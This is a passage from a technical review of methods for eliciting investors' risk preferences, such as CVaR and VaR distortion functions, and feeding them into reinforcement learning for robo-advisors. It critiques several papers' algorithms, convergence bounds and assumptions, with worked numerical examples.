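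Mistaken answers are a problem for the Gibbs weights too. If a person who minimises CVaR at 90% chooses B by mistake, it takes 26 correct choices of A to offset the mistake, because the regret of B under CVaR is 26 times the regret of A under the mean. Cheng and colleagues suggest that their approach may be fairly robust to such errors, but they don't test this. They also sketch a Bayesian alternative that includes a choice model. If the probability of choosing an option falls exponentially with its risk, about four correct answers offset the mistake at the same learning rate.

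### Counting answers instead of measuring them

Liu and colleagues keep the regret and the distinguishing power but make every answer count equally. Their sample question offers a choice between two portfolios. In the worst tenth of cases, losses run from 9 to 13 for the first portfolio and from 9.5 to 10 for the second. The first has the lower VaR at 90% (9 against 9.5). If losses rise in a straight line between the listed points, the second has the lower CVaR at 90% (9.75 against 11). The answer is therefore evidence about whether the person minimises VaR or CVaR.

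A question like this exists for any two distortion functions unless one is a multiple of the other. The proof starts with a loss distribution whose quantiles rise steeply and linearly, then adds a small perturbation that raises some quantiles and lowers others so that one riskmetric increases and the other decreases. Because the candidate set is finite, a finite pool of questions can separate all of its members.

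1. Give each of the $L$ candidates the same probability, $1/L$.
2. With probability $1-\epsilon$, select the two candidates that are currently most probable. With probability $\epsilon$, the exploration rate, select two at random.
3. Ask the question in the pool that has the most distinguishing power for the selected pair.
4. Multiply each candidate's probability by $1/(1+e^{-\kappa})$ if the person chose the option that the candidate prefers, and by $1/(1+e^{\kappa})$ if not. Then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.
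5. Repeat until the leading candidate's probability stabilises or the questions run out, and return the leader.

The two factors in step 4 come from normalised regret. For each candidate, the program divides both options' regrets by the larger regret, so the better option scores 0 and the worse one scores 1, whatever the gap between them. The learning rate $\kappa$ determines how much each answer counts. If the person picks the better option with probability at least $\bar P$, Liu and colleagues recommend $\kappa = \log\big(\bar P/(1-\bar P)\big)$, which protects against the worst case. Their experiments use $\kappa = 0.2$, which corresponds to a $\bar P$ of 0.55.

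With that value, the factors are about 0.55 and 0.45. If the person chooses the second portfolio, the odds of CVaR at 90% against VaR at 90% rise by a factor of $e^{0.2} \approx 1.22$. Choosing the first portfolio in a later round would cancel this exactly. The odds between any two candidates depend only on the difference in how many of the person's answers agree with each. A lead of $d$ answers gives odds of $e^{0.2d}$.

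The stopping rule is flawed as printed. It stops the program when the leading candidate's score has a standard deviation below 0.001 over the last $q$ rounds, but it uses the score before rescaling, which shrinks by at least 45% in every round, whatever the person answers. With 19 candidates and $\kappa = 0.2$, the rule would always stop the program by round $q + 5$. It makes sense only for the rescaled probabilities, which Liu and colleagues also plot.

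### How many answers are enough?

If two candidates start out equally likely and every question separates them, then with $\kappa = 0.2$ one candidate needs a lead of 15 answers to reach a probability of 95%. The table shows how long this takes on average and how often the wrong candidate reaches 95% first. The rows for $\kappa = 2.2$ use the rate that would suit someone who is right 90% of the time, for which a lead of two answers is enough.

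| Learning rate | Person is right | Average number of answers | Wrong candidate wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% of the time | 75 | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | 90% of the time | 19 | almost never |
| 2.2 | 60% of the time | 4 | 31% |
| 2.2 | 90% of the time | 2 | 1% |

The low learning rate is safe but slow, so a careful client answers 19 questions when two or three would have been enough. The high rate would give a confident but wrong result for nearly a third of careless clients. Nobody knows in advance whether a client is careful or careless, so estimating the error rate during the session would be an obvious improvement.

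Identifying the objective takes more answers when there are more candidates. With 19 candidates, the true one needs a lead of about 30 answers over all the others to reach 95% probability. That takes an average of about 38 answers from a person who is right 90% of the time and 150 from one who is right 60% of the time, even if every question separates the true candidate from all the others.

These figures fit the simulations reasonably well. Liu and colleagues built their questions from the historical losses of 100 stocks in the S&P 500, summarised at 20 quantiles, and set $\epsilon$ to 0.01. When the simulated person was right 90% of the time, the algorithm converged quickly. At 60%, they report that it could "preliminarily identify" the true objective after about 100 rounds. By the calculation above, a typical run would have given the true candidate a probability of about 75% by then, so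 the identification was still tentative. In a comparison where the true objective was VaR at 90%, the algorithm converged faster with adaptive questions than with questions about random pairs, and its results varied less between runs.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Liu and colleagues prove that the probability of the true candidate, $\hat Q(m)$, approaches 1 as the number of questions $m$ grows. The true objective has to be in the candidate set, and on every question the person must choose the better option with probability at least $\bar P$, which must be above one half. No candidate may be indifferent between the two options of any question. (The sample question fails this condition, since CVaR at 80% scores both portfolios at 9.5.) Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

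$$1-\hat Q(m) \le (L-1)\exp\Big(-(2\bar P-1)\,\kappa\, v\, m + 2\kappa\sqrt{2m\,a_m}\Big),$$

where $v = 2\epsilon/\big(L(L-1)\big)$ and $a_m = \log\big((L-1)\pi^2m^2/(6\delta)\big)$, with $\pi$ here meaning 3.14. The first term in the exponent measures the evidence that accumulates for the true candidate, and the second allows for bad luck. In the long run the first term wins and the error shrinks exponentially.

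The bound becomes informative only after a very large number of questions. The experiments use VaR, CVaR, the inter-quantile range and the inter-CVaR range (the same idea with tail averages) at three levels each. They also include three versions of range value at risk, three mixtures of VaR and CVaR, and the full range from best to worst outcome. That makes 19 candidates and 171 pairs, so with $\epsilon = 0.01$, $v$ is 1 in 17,100. With $\delta = 0.05$ and a person who is right 90% of the time, the bound stays above 1, and is therefore uninformative, until about $2 \times 10^{11}$ questions. If the person is right 60% of the time, it takes about $4 \times 10^{12}$. Even a person who never makes a mistake would have to answer more than $10^{11}$ questions before the bound fell below 1.

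The gap between this and 100 rounds arises because the proof counts evidence only from exploration rounds in which the program compares the true candidate with a particular rival, which is one round in 17,100 on average. The evidence therefore grows in proportion to $m/17{,}100$, while the allowance for bad luck grows in every round, roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{m}$. As a result, $m$ has to exceed several hundred times $17{,}100^2$, which is itself about 290 million. If every question separated the true candidate from all its rivals, the same formula would become informative after about 250 questions.

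A session of 100 questions contains only one exploration round on average. The other rounds compare the two leading candidates and provide almost all the evidence, but the theorem leaves them out because the true candidate may not be one of the leaders. Selecting pairs at random every time would improve the bound to about 14 million questions, although it made learning slower in the simulations. The theorem proves that the algorithm can't get stuck on a wrong candidate forever, but only the simulations support the claim that about 100 questions are enough.

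### When the true objective is not on the list

Liu and colleagues also simulated four people whose true objective was missing from the candidate set. In each case the probability of one candidate still went to 1.

| True objective | Elicited objective |
|---|---|
| CVaR at 95% | CVaR at 90% |
| Inter-quantile range at 0.6 | Inter-quantile range at 0.7 |
| Range value at risk, 60% to 90% | Range value at risk, 70% to 90% |
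| 0.3 CVaR at 80% + 0.5 CVaR at 90% + 0.2 VaR at 80% | 0.3 CVaR at 70% + 0.5 CVaR at 90% + 0.2 VaR at 70% |

They describe the elicited objectives as close to the true ones and present the results as evidence of robustness. The algorithm found the right family each time, which is reassuring, but objectives in the same family can still lead to different choices. Suppose the choice is between losing 10 for certain and taking a 6% chance of losing 15. Someone who minimises CVaR at 95% would accept the certain loss, because CVaR at that level scores the gamble at 15. Someone who minimises CVaR at 90% would take the gamble, because its score is then only 9.

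"Close" is also hard to define. Liu and colleagues measure the distance between two distortion functions by the largest vertical gap between them. By that measure, the inter-quantile range at 0.6 is at a distance of exactly 1 from all 19 candidates. The algorithm chose the candidate at 0.7 because it matched the person's answers to the questions asked more often than the other candidates did, and a different pool of questions could have led to a different choice.

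The final probability is so high because it only compares candidates with each other. Suppose a person follows their own objective 90% of the time, and the program has two candidates, both wrong. The first agrees with the person's objective on 80% of the questions and the second on 60%, so the person's answers match the first candidate 74% of the time and the second 58% of the time. After 100 questions the first candidate leads by about 16 answers, which gives it a probability of 96% against the second. After 200 questions its probability is more than 99%, even though it is still wrong.

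The program models this person as someone who holds the first candidate objective and makes mistakes 26% of the time. Real mistakes would be scattered over all the questions, whereas those caused by a missing candidate cluster on the questions where the two objectives disagree. A program could test for such clusters before accepting a result, but Liu and colleagues' algorithm does not.

Cheng and colleagues ran a similar test with 21 evenly spaced candidate values of the CVaR parameter, from 0.1 to 0.9, and a true value of 0.24. With designed questions, the program's estimate fluctuated at first and then settled on what they call the closest candidate, although 0.24 is exactly halfway between two candidates, 0.22 and 0.26. With random questions, the estimate never settled, which is arguably the better outcome here because the two candidates fit about equally well.

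A finer list of candidates would reduce the error, but it would also make the questions less informative. Liu and colleagues prove that the upper limit on how well a question can distinguish two distortion functions falls with the square of the distance between them, so halving the distance cuts the limit to a quarter. They therefore recommend well-separated candidates, arguing that robo-advisors already sort clients into a few risk profiles. That description of the industry is fair, but it doesn't show that a client's true objective is near one of the profiles.

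### Does the size of a mistake matter?

In some of their simulations, Liu and colleagues use a logit choice model, in which the person makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. If the worse option has a regret of $\Delta$ under the true objective, the person chooses the better one with probability $1/(1+e^{-\beta\Delta})$. At $\beta = 0.7$, the noisiest setting, a person who minimises VaR at 90% would answer the sample question correctly 59% of the time, because the portfolios' VaRs differ by only 0.5. A person who minimises CVaR at 90% would be right 71% of the time, because the CVaRs differ by 1.25. At $\beta = 8$, both would be right at least 98% of the time.

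The update ignores these differences, so it loses some information. Turning down an option that is better by 10 is more informative than turning down one that is better by 0.1. The loss is limited because the program tends to choose questions where the difference is large under both leading candidates.

A long argument in economics about logit models also gives a good reason to ignore the size of a mistake. In *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, Apesteguia and Ballester (2015) consider a choice between winning \$5 for certain and a gamble that pays \$1 with probability 0.9 and \$60 with probability 0.1. They use a standard expected-utility model in which the disutility of gaining $x$ is $-x^{1-\omega}/(1-\omega)$, and a higher $\omega$ means more risk aversion. A more risk-averse person should choose the gamble less often. With logit errors, the probability of choosing it falls from 87%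 at $\omega = 0$ to 22% at $\omega = 0.75$, but then rises to 33% at $\omega = 2$ and 44% at $\omega = 5$.

This happens because, as *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration* (2019) explains, extreme risk aversion shrinks the utility of every gamble towards zero. The differences between options shrink too, and the logit model treats small differences as near indifference. A person with an $\omega$ of 2 therefore chooses this gamble as often as one with an $\omega$ of about 0.32, so their answers to this question can't distinguish them. When Apesteguia and Ballester reanalysed the choices of 253 people in an earlier experiment, they estimated average risk aversion at 0.66 with the logit model and 0.75 with a model that lacks this defect. For the most risk-averse participants, the estimates were 1.46 and 1.87 respectively.

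A random parameter model avoids the defect. It places the error in the person's risk aversion instead of in the comparison, as if the person were slightly more or less cautious on each occasion. Sung and Wincelberg (2026) point out a different problem with this model in *Risk Aversion Reversals*. If every risk-averse person prefers the safer of two options, the model predicts that they will always choose it, so it can't account for someone choosing the riskier one by mistake. Researchers often deal with this by adding a small fixed probability of choosing at random.

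Sung and Wincelberg also show that, even with better noise models, the usual utility functions can make the less risk-averse of two people appear more cautious. In one example, Anne is more risk averse than Bob and makes fewer errors. Offered \$8 for certain or an even chance of \$4 or \$12, Anne is predicted to take the certain amount 60% of the time and Bob 57%. When all the amounts are tripled, the predictions are 62% for Anne and 65% for Bob. Such reversals can occur with the two most common families of utility functions, even if each person has their own pattern of errors and the noise varies continuously from question to question. Some other families avoid them, including certain sums of exponential or power functions.

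Distortion risk measures are less prone to this problem because they score a guaranteed loss at its own value. As the CVaR level rises from 0 to 100%, option B's score rises from 1.5 to 15 while A's stays at 2, so a logit chooser picks A more often. Reversals can still happen when both options are risky. Suppose the first option loses 15 with probability 0.1 and 5 otherwise, and the second loses 15 with probability 0.1, 10 with probability 0.45 and nothing with probability 0.45. Both lose 6 on average, and the first is safer. At $\beta = 0.7$, a person who minimises CVaR at 50% chooses the first option 94% of the time, but a person who minimises CVaR at 90% chooses it only half the time, because both options lose 15 in the worst 10% of cases.

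This second kind of reversal may not be a fault. *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models* (2024) notes that the usual requirement assumes the preference for the safer option gets stronger as risk aversion increases. That assumption is false for CVaR in this example.

Liu and colleagues' update avoids the dispute by assuming only that people choose the better option more than half the time. Sung and Wincelberg show that a utility-based model also reduces to this assumption when the noise can vary freely between questions. The update assumes nothing about how errors depend on stakes, so a wrong assumption about that can't bias it. That seems a good trade-off for a system that has to work for clients whose error patterns nobody has measured.

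### Errors that do not average out

People must still be right more than half the time on every question, and each new answer must have an independent chance of being right. The simulations ensure this independence by drawing a new random error each time, but real people's answers may not be independent. For a given pair of leading candidates, the algorithm always selects the same question from its pool, so it can ask that question many times in a row. A person who remembers their first answer will probably repeat it. If that answer was a mistake and there are only two candidates, 15 repetitions are enough to give the wrong one a probability of 95%. Limiting repeats, or rotating among several questions that distinguish the candidates about equally well, would make the number of answers a more meaningful measure of the evidence.

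Some errors also shift answers in a consistent direction. In *FinTech Brings a Bias from Psychology Labs to a Two-trillion-dollar Market*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked more than 3,000 experienced American investors how large a fall in a \$100,000 portfolio they could tolerate over a year. When the largest fall, 40%, was listed first, 39% of respondents chose it, compared with 28% when it was listed last. In a later randomised trial with 7,141 clients of a Chinese robo-advisor, reversing the order of the answers raised the share of clients in the most risk-tolerant category from 48% to 57%. Among clients who bought the advisor's managed products, it also raised the average investment in the riskiest strategy by 3,280 yuan.

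The effect could be smaller in a choice between two portfolios, which nobody has tested with this algorithm, but even a small effect could make the answers misleading. Suppose a client weakly prefers the better portfolio and picks it 55% of the time on average, 6 points more often when it comes first and 6 points less often when it comes second. If it always comes second, the client picks it only 49% of the time, and each new answer is slightly more likely to mislead the program than to inform it. Showing the portfolios in random order restores the 55% average and requires no extra questions.

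A harder problem is that different measures of risk attitude disagree. *The Dark Factor of Personality and Risk-Taking* cites a comparison of six methods in which 88% of participants switched between risk-averse and risk-seeking behaviour at least once. An algorithm that always asks for a choice between two portfolios avoids mixing methods, but it may converge on an attitude specific to this type of question. Extra rounds can't correct for that because they all use the same format.

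Attitudes to risk may even change during the session. *How to reveal people's preferences* compared the popular methods that present choices in a list and found substantial differences within 30 minutes for most of them. The update weights early and late answers equally. If a client answers 50 questions as someone who minimises VaR at 90% and the next 50 as someone who minimises CVaR at 90%, the evidence from the two halves roughly cancels out, and the program cannot distinguish this client from one who chose at random.

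## What is passed from the elicitation stage to the reinforcement learning stage?

When the questions end, Liu and colleagues' program keeps the most probable distortion function and drops the others, although it could pass on all the probabilities instead. The second stage then searches for the policy that minimises

$$\rho_{h\mid y_0}\,(W_0 - W_T),$$

where $W_0$ is the starting wealth, $W_T$ is the final wealth, and $y_0$ records whether the market starts in a rising (bull) or falling (bear) phase. The program scores losses separately for the two phases. The function $h$ determines how to weigh losses of different sizes, and the researchers had to choose everything else. They let the policy trade a stock index for ten days without discounting, and they added a penalty for each day on which wealth is below its starting value. None of this comes from the person's answers.

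In the published experiments, the elicitation stage passes nothing to the reinforcement learning stage, because Liu and colleagues test the two separately. They train policies for ten objectives, but only three of these (CVaR, the inter-quantile range and the inter-CVaR range, all at 90%) are among the 19 candidates in their elicitation experiments, so those experiments could not have produced the other seven.

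### Reading risk tolerance off a portfolio

People who already invest reveal something about their attitude to risk through what they hold. Yu, Wang and Dong (2020), in *Learning Risk Preferences from Investment Portfolios Using Inverse Optimization*, try to recover it. Ordinary portfolio optimisation starts from an attitude to risk and computes the best holdings, while inverse optimisation starts from the holdings and computes the attitude that would make them best. Yu and colleagues assume that the investor chooses portfolio weights $x$ to minimise

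$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,x^{\top}Qx - r\,c^{\top}x.$$

The covariance matrix $Q$ describes how much the assets vary and move together, $c$ lists their expected returns, and $r$ is the investor's risk tolerance. Dividing by $r$ gives the mean-variance objective with $\theta = 1/(2r)$.

Suppose an investor can hold cash, which earns nothing, and a share fund with an expected return $c$ of 6% and a variance $Q$ of 0.04. The best fraction of wealth to put in the fund is $rc/Q$, where $r$ is the investor's risk tolerance. An investor who puts half their money there must therefore have a risk tolerance of $0.5 \times 0.04 / 0.06$, or one third.

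With hundreds of assets and a ban on negative holdings, no such formula exists. The program instead uses the optimality conditions, a set of equations and inequalities that hold exactly when no permitted change would improve the portfolio. Each time it sees a new portfolio $y_t$, it solves

$$\min_{r}\ \tfrac{1}{2}(r - r_{t-1})^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{\sqrt{t}}\,\lVert y_t - x(r)\rVert^2,$$

where $x(r)$ is the best portfolio for risk tolerance $r$. The first term keeps the estimate near the previous one, and the second moves it towards a value that explains the new portfolio. The estimate can therefore follow an investor whose attitude changes, although later portfolios have less influence.

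To check the method, Yu and colleagues generated portfolios from known risk tolerances between 0.5 and 20 and started the program from guesses between 1 and 10. With the best settings, the average squared relative error was below one billionth. But the program was given the same expected returns used to generate the portfolios, and real investors don't disclose theirs. If the investor in the example expected the fund to return 3%, the same holdings would imply a risk tolerance of two thirds. Constraints can also make it impossible to determine an investor's exact risk tolerance. If an investor who expects 6% and can't borrow puts everything in the fund, any risk tolerance of two thirds or more is consistent with that choice.

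### From holdings to a target return

Wang and Yu, two of the three researchers and both at the investment company Vanguard, then built a full pipeline in *Robo-Advising: Enhancing Investment with Inverse Optimization and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They no longer assume that the program knows the investor's expected returns. Their method has six steps.

1. Estimate the covariance matrix from past prices.
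2. Keep the risk tolerance at its last value and find the expected returns, as close as possible to the last estimate, that make the observed portfolio nearly optimal.
3. Keep those expected returns fixed and update the risk tolerance in the same way.
4. Multiply each asset's inferred return by its weight in the portfolio and add up the results, which gives the portfolio's expected return $z_t$.
5. Compound the quarterly values of $z_t$ into an annual figure and average it with an estimate from yearly data. The result is the target return $z$.
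6. Train a policy that trades daily for a year and minimises the variance of final wealth, subject to an expected return of $z$.

With a starting wealth of 1 and $N = 252$ trading days, the second stage solves

$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathrm{Var}(W_N)\quad\text{subject to}\quad E[W_N] = 1 + z.$$

Standard reinforcement learning can't minimise a variance directly, because a variance is not the expected value of a sum of payoffs. Wang and Yu therefore train the policy to minimise $E[(W_N - \omega)^2]$ and slowly adjust the number $\omega$ until average final wealth equals $1 + z$. If average wealth is too high, $\omega$ has to fall, but the published update has the opposite sign, presumably a misprint. They use deep deterministic policy gradient, a reinforcement learning method for continuous actions such as portfolio weights. The network's last layer makes all weights positive and makes them sum to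 1, so the policy can't borrow, bet against a stock or hold cash.

The first stage passes on only the target return $z$, and the investor's holdings don't determine it. The best portfolio depends on the risk tolerance $r$ and the expected returns $c$ only through their product, so doubling $r$ and halving $c$ leaves the same portfolio optimal but halves $z$. The program's answer therefore depends on its initial guesses, which are a small constant for $r$ and historical average returns for $c$. Wang and Yu tried five initial values of $r$ from 1 to 10 and report that the choice affects the estimated return. The estimate also depends on the frequency of the data. For the year to March 2020, the quarterly estimates compound to about 15%, while the yearly estimate is 20.9%. Wang and Yu also inferred the required return directly as a constraint, and the results were very similar once they had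 set suitable bounds.

Even a correct target can make the policy do the opposite of what the investor would want. The investor in the example, who holds half their money in a fund they expect to return 6%, has a target of 3%. If the fund's true expected return is 4%, a policy has to put 75% of the money in the fund to reach that target, but someone with a risk tolerance of one third who knew the true figure would cut their holding to 33%. If the fund's expected return fell to 2%, no portfolio without borrowing could reach the target, so $\omega$ would keep rising. For very large $\omega$, minimising $E[(W_N - \omega)^2]$ amounts to maximising expected wealth regardless of variance. A fixed target might suit a client who needs a particular sum by a particular date, but the inverse optimisation step provides no evidence of such a need.

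In some of Wang and Yu's results, the target has no effect on the policy. They draw a new random set of stocks for every training episode to avoid overfitting. With long enough training, the policy converges to equal weights, and some of the policies they selected did so. An equal-weight portfolio is the same for every target, so backtesting these policies can't show whether inferring the target was useful. Vanguard's client data is confidential, so Wang and Yu treated the S&P 500 index as the portfolio of one representative investor instead of using a client's portfolio.

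### Payoffs from people, risk level from the designer

A system can also learn from a person who compares two trajectories, which are complete records of what happened in a run, and picks the better one. *RA-PbRL* (Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of feedback to train policies for risk objectives such as CVaR. The person is more likely to pick the better trajectory when the difference in payoff is larger, so the algorithm can estimate payoffs from many comparisons. It then looks for a policy with a good CVaR. The level of CVaR is an input to the algorithm, and the experiments use levels between 60% and 95%.

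The CVaR level could not have been inferred from these answers, because each answer is a choice between two completed trajectories and so involves no risk. Someone who minimises mean loss and someone who minimises CVaR at 99% would both prefer a run that lost 2 to one that lost 15. More comparisons would improve the estimated payoffs but give no information about the distortion function.

The comparisons also can't show how a trajectory's total payoff is divided among its steps. Zhao and colleagues therefore require risk measures to depend only on each trajectory's total, and they prove that static and nested risk both have versions that meet this requirement.

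The payoffs have to be accurate in size as well as in order. Suppose a policy has a 5% chance of losing 15, and the alternative is a certain loss of 5. The policy's CVaR at 90% is a loss of 7.5, so the certain loss is better. If the algorithm underestimates the large loss as 9, the CVaR drops to 4.5 and the policy looks better, even though the outcomes are still in the correct order. The estimated sizes depend on the choice model, because the algorithm infers how much worse one trajectory is from how consistently people reject it.

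More recent work has kept this division between learned payoffs and a chosen risk level. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) studies an adversary who reverses some of the person's answers. Its algorithm gives less weight to comparisons in directions where its payoff estimates are uncertain, since a false answer there would do the most damage. It passes a set of plausible payoffs to the planning step, but the designer still supplies the CVaR level. That level affects how accurate the payoffs need to be, because CVaR at 90% can give a bad trajectory ten times the weight it has in the mean, so an error in its payoff can matter ten times as much.

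*Risk-aware* can also refer to limiting how far a model drifts from its original version, rather than to a person's attitude to bad outcomes. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) use the term this way in *Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure*, where they train language models on pairs of responses that people have ranked. Direct preference optimisation makes the preferred response more likely without first estimating payoffs, so it has no separate elicitation stage. Zhang and colleagues add a risk measure to the training objective. At each token (a word or part of a word), it measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of the original model. The designer sets the risk parameter, so the human rankings do not affect how cautious the method is. In a test on film reviews, with the parameter between 0.95 and 0.99, the method predicted people's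 preferences about as well as a comparable method without the risk measure, or better, and the model drifted less from the original.

*Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (Tung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) infers the user's attitude to risk. Simulated users compared actions with uncertain results, such as a robot turning left or slowing down near pedestrians. The researchers ran each of seven actions 50 times in simulation to estimate its distribution of outcomes. From the users' comparisons, the learner estimated how much they cared about five features, including progress and collisions, and the parameters of a prospect-theory model. It chose actions with lower regret than a learner that assumed expected utility when users were risk-sensitive, but did worse when users maximised expected utility, because it had more parameters to estimate. The researchers haven't yet tested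 the method on people, and they use the learned model to select a single action rather than to train a policy.

Their comparison also shows why a designer can't safely add a risk measure to payoffs learned from choices between gambles. With the standard parameters in these simulations, a 1% chance of the worst outcome is weighted as if it were roughly 6 to 8%. A learner that assumes expected utility fits the extra caution by lowering its estimate of that outcome's payoff. Minimising CVaR in a second stage then adds the caution again.

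Suppose someone who minimises CVaR at 90% has chosen A over B, and a risk-neutral learner therefore treats the loss of 15 as a loss of 21. The person then has to choose between a certain loss of 10 and a 6% chance of losing 15. They score the gamble at 9, so they take it. A program that applies CVaR at 90% to the inflated loss of 21 scores the gamble at 12.6, so it takes the certain loss of 10.

### Static or nested risk

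Even a correct distortion function leaves some decisions open when losses arrive over time. Suppose a person minimises CVaR at 90% and faces two independent steps, each with a 10% chance of losing 1. The total loss is 0 with probability 0.81, 1 with probability 0.18 and 2 with probability 0.01. Static risk looks at this total. The worst tenth of cases consists of the 1% in which the person loses 2 and another 9% in which they lose 1, so the score is

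$$\frac{0.01 \times 2 + 0.09 \times 1}{0.1} = 1.1.$$

Nested risk starts from the last step. Whatever happened before, the CVaR of the second loss is 1, so the calculation replaces the second step with a certain loss of 1. The first step then leads to a total of 1 or 2, and the average over the worst tenth of cases is 2. The gap grows with the number of steps:

| Steps | Static CVaR at 90% | Nested CVaR at 90% | Chance of losing at every step |
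|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 1.1 | 2 | 1% |
| 5 | 1.9 | 5 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 10 | 1 in 10 billion |

The scores are identical when there is only one step, so one-off choices can't show which kind of risk a person cares about. Over ten steps, the nested objective would justify accepting a sure loss of almost 10 to avoid a gamble that loses 1 on average.

Nested risk also depends on when the uncertainty is resolved. If a single draw decided the total loss, with the same probabilities of 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01, the nested score would be 1.1 instead of 2. Two policies with the same distribution of total losses can therefore have different nested scores. Zhao and colleagues list this as a limitation of nested risk measures, along with the fact that they are hard to interpret.

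A different drawback of static risk is that the policy can behave as if it were risk neutral after a bad start. Suppose the person has lost 1 at the first step and can now buy insurance against the second loss. Someone who applies CVaR at 90% to the second step alone would pay up to 1. But under the static objective, a policy that buys insurance after a first loss for a premium $p$ has a total CVaR of $1 + p$, compared with 1.1 for never buying it, so the policy should pay at most 0.1, the average loss at the second step. A client who watched it refuse insurance at 0.5 might reasonably think it had ignored their answers.

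The pipelines settle this question by assumption. Liu and colleagues use static risk. In their infinite-horizon experiments, Cheng and colleagues assume that the person scores each state by the nested rule

$$V(x) = C(x) + \gamma \min_a \rho\big(V(X^{x,a})\big),$$

where $C(x)$ is the immediate cost, $X^{x,a}$ is the next state after action $a$, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. All their candidates follow this rule, so no answer could count against it. Zhang and colleagues prefer nested risk because it allows step-by-step computation, which is a good reason for a programmer but says nothing about what people want.

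Researchers could test whether a person minimises static or nested CVaR by describing the two-step gamble one step at a time and asking whether the person would pay 1.5 to avoid it. Someone who minimises static CVaR at 90% would refuse, and someone who minimises the nested version would pay. Neither Liu and colleagues' questions nor Cheng and colleagues' one-period questions include such a test.

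### How much to invest

A distortion function also can't determine how large a position to take. If every gain and loss doubles, the score doubles:

$$\rho_h(\lambda L) = \lambda\,\rho_h(L)\quad\text{for } \lambda \ge 0.$$

In Liu and colleagues' trading problem, wealth changes each day by the position times the change in the index. Borrowing costs nothing, and the published formulation includes neither a position limit nor a required return. If some policy scores below zero, repeatedly doubling all its positions keeps improving the score, so there is no best policy. If no policy scores below zero, never trading is optimal because it scores exactly zero.

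Suppose holding one unit of a fund for ten days gains 0.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 4 and a normal distribution. Its CVaR at 90% is about 6.6. Holding none has a CVaR of zero, which is better than the CVaR of one unit or any smaller holding. Now suppose a strategy gains 1 with probability 0.96 and loses 100 otherwise. Its VaR at 95% is −1, and at a thousand times the size its VaR is −1,000. A policy trained to minimise VaR would keep expanding this strategy, although it loses about 3 per unit on average.

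For the inter-quantile range, the best policy is never to trade, because the range can't be negative and not trading gives a range of zero. Not trading also avoids the daily penalties for falling below the starting wealth. Yet the policies that Liu and colleagues plot for this objective buy in some states and sell in others. Their policy for the inter-CVaR range tends to hold nothing when wealth is high and prices are low, but buys when both are low. An investor who never trades always keeps their starting wealth, so the trades plotted at other wealth levels reflect either imperfect training or states that the best policy would never reach.

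A limit on positions would rule out infinite scaling. But if the policy can scale all its positions together, the best choice is still either zero or the limit, so the designer's limit determines how much the client invests. A return target, as in Wang and Yu's pipeline, forces the policy to trade, but someone has to choose the target. Mean-variance objectives don't have this problem, because variance grows with the square of the position. For the fund in the example, a client with $\theta = 0.025$ would hold half a unit.

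Asking clients how much of a given portfolio they want would be informative. If their objective were a distortion riskmetric, they would want either none or as much as possible. A client who asks for a moderate amount has a concern that the distortion function leaves out.

The scale of $h$ is a related problem. A person's choices don't reveal whether the function is $h$ or $2h$, because both rank all options the same way. This doesn't matter if the second stage minimises only the riskmetric, but Liu and colleagues' training also includes the daily penalties, so doubling $h$ changes the balance between the two. In the published formulas, the penalties are in units of money, while the algorithm computes the riskmetric from losses as a share of starting wealth. With a starting wealth of 300,000, a 1% fall would add 3,000 to the penalties for each day it lasted but only about 0.01 to the riskmetric.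 The code may well rescale the penalties, but the person's answers still provide no basis for choosing the balance.

### Reference points, time and unfamiliar outcomes

The choice of zero point can reverse how a prospect-theory objective ranks policies, but it doesn't affect the ranking under a distortion riskmetric, because adding the same amount to every loss never changes which option the riskmetric prefers. Suppose a client can gain 3 for certain or take an even chance of gaining 6 or nothing. With exponents of 0.88, losses weighted 2.25 times as heavily as gains, and no distortion of probabilities, a client who compares outcomes with their current wealth takes the certain gain. A client who was expecting to gain 6 sees the certain option as a loss of 3 and gambles. Tung and colleagues' model includes a reference point, but optimising a policy that runs for months would also require a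 rule for how that point moves. After a good first half of the year, some clients may still compare their wealth with what they deposited, while others compare it with the latest statement.

Liu and colleagues don't specify in their sample question when the losses would occur. Their policy trades for ten days, so a client who invests for a year would go through about 25 periods. Each period starts with a new $W_0$, and the policy doesn't depend on what happened in earlier ones. The risk is therefore static within each period but not over the year, and the client probably cares about risk over the year.

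The same $h$ also applies in bull and bear markets. Wang and Yu cite evidence that investors become more risk averse in downturns, so answers given in a rising market may not describe the same client after a crash. Yu and colleagues' method allows for such changes by updating the risk tolerance with every new portfolio, but Wang and Yu's pipeline compresses a year into one target.

Discounting can't be inferred from answers to one-off questions if both options pay out at the same time. This hardly matters over ten days, because discounting at 3% a year changes the value of a loss by only about 0.1%, but over 30 years it reduces the value by nearly 60%. Cheng and colleagues did infer the discount factor in their second simulation, but their simulated person answered every question with a complete policy, which few real clients could do.

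An elicited objective that is accurate for the losses in the questions can also be inaccurate for the losses the policy produces. Cheng and colleagues suggest measuring misspecification by the difference between the best candidate's score and the true score on the particular loss that the second stage will evaluate, so the error depends on what the policy does. Liu and colleagues' stock-based questions show only 20 quantiles, so a disaster with a 1% chance barely appears in them. Suppose a client's answers select range value at risk between 70% and 90%, which ignores the worst tenth of cases. This may be a reasonable summary for ordinary stocks, because stocks with large losses at the 90% level usually have large losses beyond it too. But a policy trained on this objective can lower its score by moving losses into the worst tenth, and the client has never seen a portfolio like that.

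The program could reduce this problem by training a few policies early and asking the client to choose between their loss distributions. Liu and colleagues' update works for any pair of distributions that the candidates aren't indifferent between, so it wouldn't need modification to use the client's answers.

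## How does reinforcement learning optimise a risk objective it has been given?

Given the right distortion function, the second stage has to find a policy that makes the riskmetric of the total loss small. Standard reinforcement learning breaks a long problem into single steps and solves them backwards from the end, which gives the wrong answer for most static risk objectives.

### Why working backwards fails

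For expected loss, the best policy satisfies a recursion known as the Bellman equation:

$$V(s) = \min_a \big\{ c(s,a) + \gamma\,E[V(s')] \big\}.$$

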